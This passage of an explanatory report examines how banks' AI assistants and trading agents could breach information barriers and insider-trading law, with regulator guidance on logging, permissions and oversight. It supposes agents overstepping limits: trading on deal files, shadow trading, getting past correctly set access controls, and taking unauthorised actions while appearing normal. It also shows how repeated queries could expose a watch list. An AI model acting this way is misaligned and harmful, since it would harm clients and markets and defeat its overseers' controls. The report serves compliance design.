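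Documents that are harmless separately can also add up to MNPI, as the FCA points out in guidance that ACA Group cites. Suppose the travel system shows that three merger bankers flew to Birch's home city, and the credit department has an enquiry about a large loan to Alder. Neither record has a confidentiality label, but a search tool could combine them in seconds.

Software vendors mainly respond by giving the tool the same access as its user. Intapp, which sells compliance software to investment banks, says its assistant, Celeste, cannot see any client or deal that its user is not allowed to see. *Control 2.4*, a guide to Microsoft's Copilot assistant, describes barriers that stop Copilot from searching across separated groups of users. Its companion guide, *Control 1.22*, applies these barriers to agents.

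These descriptions of the design include no test results. The design reproduces any mistakes in the existing permissions. If 46 people can open a folder meant for 40, the assistant will search it for all 46. A barrier between departments does not separate two deals inside investment banking, so Michael and colleagues suggest dividing the data by deal team as well.

### Who is liable

Michael and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that no reported case had addressed insider trading by or through an AI model. Two months earlier, Manabat found no statute or SEC rule on insider trading by AI, and no known real example of an AI system trading on inside information against its designers' intentions. The SEC had proposed rules on conflicts of interest in brokers' and advisers' use of predictive software but withdrew them in June 2025.

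General insider trading law still applies. The SEC must show that someone bought or sold securities on the basis of MNPI, in breach of a duty, and with intent to deceive. Suppose the bank's trading agent finds Alder's plan in a shared index and buys Birch shares. Michael and colleagues expect the SEC to look at the people who designed the agent, gave it access, deployed it or supervised it. The SEC does not need to prove that the program itself had an intention. A firm is at risk if those people knew, or consciously avoided knowing, that the agent could use MNPI in breach of a duty.

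If an engineer knew that the index included the Lantern folder and connected the trading agent anyway, a court might treat the engineer's knowledge as the bank's. The bank might reply that the engineer was too junior for their knowledge to count as the bank's, an argument that Citigroup made successfully about one of its traders in Australia. If the engineer gave the agent access to the folder by mistake, intent would be much harder to prove.

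American courts also disagree about what "on the basis of" means. Some require proof that the trader used the secret, while others require only that the trader knowingly possessed it. A bank could defend itself in the first kind of court by rerunning the agent without Alder's plan and showing that it still bought Birch, but this might not help in the second kind.

The defence in Rule 14e-3 raises another difficulty because it depends on what the *individuals* who made the investment decision knew. If the agent picked the trade and a trader with no inside information approved it, the bank could argue that the only individual involved didn't have the information. The SEC could answer that whoever gave the agent the deal files had, in effect, made the decision in advance. Both arguments are inferences from the rule's wording, but the SEC's seems better, since otherwise a firm could avoid the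 rule by letting software read confidential information instead of people.

An agent might also get past an access control that people had set correctly. Dorozhko, a hacker, broke into a computer to read a company's earnings report and traded on it. In 2009 an appeals court let the SEC pursue him even though he owed the company no duty. Manabat doubts that the SEC would bring a standard insider trading case if an agent did this on its own, but thinks the firm would probably face some liability under the securities laws.

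The duty to maintain reasonable procedures probably puts firms at more direct risk, because the SEC can enforce it even if nobody trades. A bank whose traders could search deal files through an AI assistant would be in much the same position as Virtu with its shared password. Michael and colleagues explain that courts judge what is reasonable partly by what other firms do, and that the industry has not yet settled on standards for AI. This uncertainty can also help a firm, since the law doesn't require perfection, so a firm with well-designed controls may have acted reasonably even if one fails.

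An agent that has read Alder's plan could obey an instruction never to trade Birch and still buy shares in a rival, Cedar, that would probably rise on news of a takeover in the industry. This practice is called *shadow trading*. A confidentiality agreement may forbid the bank from profiting from the plan in any way, so the bank would need to record which uses each agreement allows and which securities each secret could affect.

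Britain's FCA does not plan extra rules for AI and relies on its existing ones. ACA Group says the firm and its senior managers remain accountable if an AI tool contributes to a leak. It also advises firms to make sure they can reconstruct who had access to the information and whether an AI tool retrieved, stored or disclosed it.

### What FINRA and the OCC ask about

The OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), guidance for its examiners, on November 4, 2026. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. The framework concentrates on generative AI and agents, both of which other American banking guidance issued in April had excluded. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) notes that the OCC mostly describes what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. FINRA's wording is equally cautious.

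| | FINRA's 2026 oversight report | OCC's November 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Firms covered | Brokers that belong to FINRA | National banks, federal savings associations, and federal branches and agencies of foreign banks |
| Logs | Firms may store prompts and outputs, and record which model version they used and when | Banks may need to watch for sensitive information in prompts and logs |
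| Permissions | Firms may consider how to monitor agents' access to systems and handling of data | Agents may need the fewest permissions that their task allows; a bank may document which data each may open and who may use it |
| Reconstructing an agent's actions | Firms may consider how to track actions and decisions; long chains of reasoning can be hard to trace | Banks may keep records sufficient to reconstruct significant actions |
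| Force | No new requirements; existing rules on supervision and record-keeping apply | No new requirements or supervisory expectations; existing law applies |

The logs that FINRA describes would show a trader's question, the assistant's answer and the model version, but not necessarily which files the assistant opened. The OCC's idea of records sufficient to reconstruct an action is more demanding. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* advises banks to keep the relevant inputs, sources, tool calls, approvals and overrides. Even these records might not show which source an answer came from. Janssen's provenance record would add that link.

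The OCC also offers a simpler test. A bank may document each agent's purpose and permitted access, and examiners may treat activity outside that purpose as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable. Suppose the bank approves an assistant to summarise published research, but it opens the Lantern folder. An examiner can find the failure by comparing the assistant's log with its permissions, without proving that anything in the answer came from the folder. Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) suggests that banks make this comparison themselves.

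The OCC's examples of risk fit information barriers less well. The agency describes four illustrative tiers, with autonomous payments in the highest and general questions from employees in the lowest. An assistant that answers traders' questions does not belong in the lowest tier if it can search deal files, because that tier assumes the tool has no access to customer or financial data. A leak also can't be undone, and the OCC associates irreversible actions with the highest tier.

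Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that the OCC is also concerned that an agent can keep running normally while it takes unauthorised actions. An assistant that leaked information would be hard to notice because it would still answer promptly and cause no technical fault.

Neither document can be the sole basis for a penalty. FINRA states in its report's introduction that the report creates no legal requirements or new interpretations of existing ones. An OCC examiner cannot issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal finding that a bank must fix something, solely because a national bank departs from the OCC's framework. Since November 2, 2026, such a finding has required an actual legal violation or an imprudent practice that meets set criteria for financial risk, according to Crowell & Moring. An examiner who finds loose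 permissions may therefore only be able to raise a concern. The SEC could go further with a broker under the 1988 Act.

Voluntary guidance can still matter in court if enough firms adopt it that it becomes industry practice. Similarly, Young (2026) writes in *AI In The Crosshairs* that others could judge a firm by the 230 control objectives in a framework from a Treasury partnership with financial firms, even though none is binding. Tolomia (2026), citing a Reuters report, writes that examiners from the OCC and the Federal Reserve already raise AI in every routine examination, though so far mainly to learn what banks are doing.

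### How far the comparison with people holds

No regulator has published a rule on how to adapt information barriers designed for people to software. The table compares the two kinds of barrier feature by feature, and the last column shows which judgements are inferences.

| Barrier among people | Closest equivalent for an AI system | How well it carries over | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate offices and files | Permissions on folders, indexes and tools | Well, if the permissions are right | Advice from ACA Group and Michael and colleagues |
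| Need to know | Access limited to one project and purpose | Well, because software can check every request | OCC's purpose statements; applying them to deals is an inference |
| Wall-crossing | Access to deal files for one session | Better than among people, if nothing from the session survives | Inference |
| Release once the secret is public or stale | Deleting notes and index entries | Badly for a model trained on the files | OCC's concern about retained data; the rest is inference |
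| Secret watch list | A tool whose answers do not depend on the list | Badly if the tool refuses to discuss listed companies | Inference from brokers' experience |
| Managers above the wall | A shared index, or an agent that coordinates others | Closely, and with the same danger | Inference |
| Fear of dismissal or prosecution | None | Not at all; only the people responsible for the system can be punished | Manabat |
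| E-mails and access logs | Logs of prompts, files opened and outputs | The log can be fuller, but may omit what an answer was derived from | FINRA's guidance and Janssen's argument |

**Memory.** An analyst who crosses the wall cannot forget Birch's forecasts afterwards, but the bank can keep an AI agent from carrying them into later sessions by clearing its memory and notes after each one.

Deleting deal files does not remove what a model has already learned from them. The safest remedy is probably to go back to a version that was not trained on them. Michael and colleagues point out that old information is less likely to remain material, so the bank can reduce the problem by waiting before it trains on the files. If it uses only deals that closed at least a year ago, most of their secrets will be public or out of date. It would still have to exclude any that remain sensitive, such as a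 plan that the client may revive, and its confidentiality agreements might forbid the training altogether.

**Refusals.** Brokers learned long ago that withdrawing a recommendation can reveal confidential information. An AI assistant makes this problem worse because a trader can question it repeatedly with little effort. Suppose the bank follows 5,000 companies, 50 of them on its watch list, and the assistant refuses to discuss those 50. A trader could recover the whole list by writing a short script that asks about all 5,000.

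The bank might try to hide the list by making the assistant also refuse a random 5 percent of questions about other companies. Asking about every company once would then produce about 298 refusals, 50 of them for listed companies. A refusal would raise the chance that a company is on the list from 1 percent to about 17 percent. If the trader asked about every company three times, all 50 listed companies would be refused every time, but on average fewer than one unlisted company would be (4,950 × 0.05³ ≈ 0.6).

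A better solution is to give the public-side assistant no access to the watch list or the deal files. It then answers questions about Birch from public sources, whether or not there is a deal. Error messages need care too, because "you do not have permission to view 14 documents about Birch" also hints at a deal. ACA Group advises firms to test whether users can infer restricted information as well as retrieve it.

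**Systems above the wall.** An index that covers both sides of the bank holds everything a senior manager above the wall might know, in far more detail. An agent that assigns work to other agents can also hold information from both sides, and its requests may reveal confidential information. An agent that checks trades for insider dealing also needs the watch list.

The bank could let the surveillance agent read from both sides but write only to the control room, as Sandhu's labels would require. That write restriction would not work for a coordinating agent that has to send instructions to both sides. The bank would instead need one coordinator for each side, with a person or a narrow set of rules deciding what passes between them.

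### Whether AI makes barriers easier to enforce

A bank can control an agent in ways it can't control a banker. The agent has no bonus and no friends on the trading floor. Software can check every file it tries to open, and the bank can test it on thousands of invented questions before using it on a real deal. If agents do much of the routine work on a deal, the team might need 15 people instead of 40, so fewer people could leak information. AI can also improve surveillance. In 2012, most brokers read only a random sample of e-mails, whereas a model could read them all.

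These advantages have limits. Agents add new ways for a secret to leak without closing the old ones, and a banker can still telephone a trader. Smaller deal teams are only a prediction, and firms might use the time saved to work on more deals. Having a model read every message also creates false alarms. If staff send 200,000 messages a day and the model wrongly flags one in 1,000, reviewers get 200 false alerts. A firm could have a person approve each message that an agent sends across the wall, but 500 messages in an eight-hour day would leave that person less than a minute for each. Crowell & Moring report that the OCC warns against human review that amounts to "a nominal click".

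AI could make barriers harder to enforce because they have partly depended on data being inconvenient to reach. LSEG, a financial data company, observes that investment banks' departments often use separate systems, with specialists who control access to the data, and that AI in shared workflows could lower those barriers. Developers promote this as a benefit. Manabat quotes a page from the website of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, that recommends agents to financial firms because their data sits in "fragmented systems that don't talk to each other". But some of that fragmentation keeps Alder's plan away from the trading floor. Once a tool connects the systems, one wrong permission can expose every current deal to anyone who types in a company's name.

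A defender of the tools could reply that inconvenience was never a good control. Virtu's employees could open customer records without any AI, and the transferred employee with old permissions could have opened the Lantern folder by hand. A search tool also makes such permission mistakes easier to find. An auditor could log in as a trader every night and run a script that queries the tool about each live deal. The bank would need to repeat all its tests whenever the vendor changes the model, since the new version might behave differently.

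This reply is convincing for files marked as secret, because the auditor knows what to look for. It is much weaker for secrets that a tool could assemble from unlabelled records such as travel bookings and credit enquiries, because nobody can list every combination in advance. A separate index for the public side, containing only material the bank has approved for it, would protect both kinds of secret better than one large index with a filter for each user. However, the bank would have to maintain two indexes, and public-side staff would lose access to some harmless documents that nobody had approved yet.
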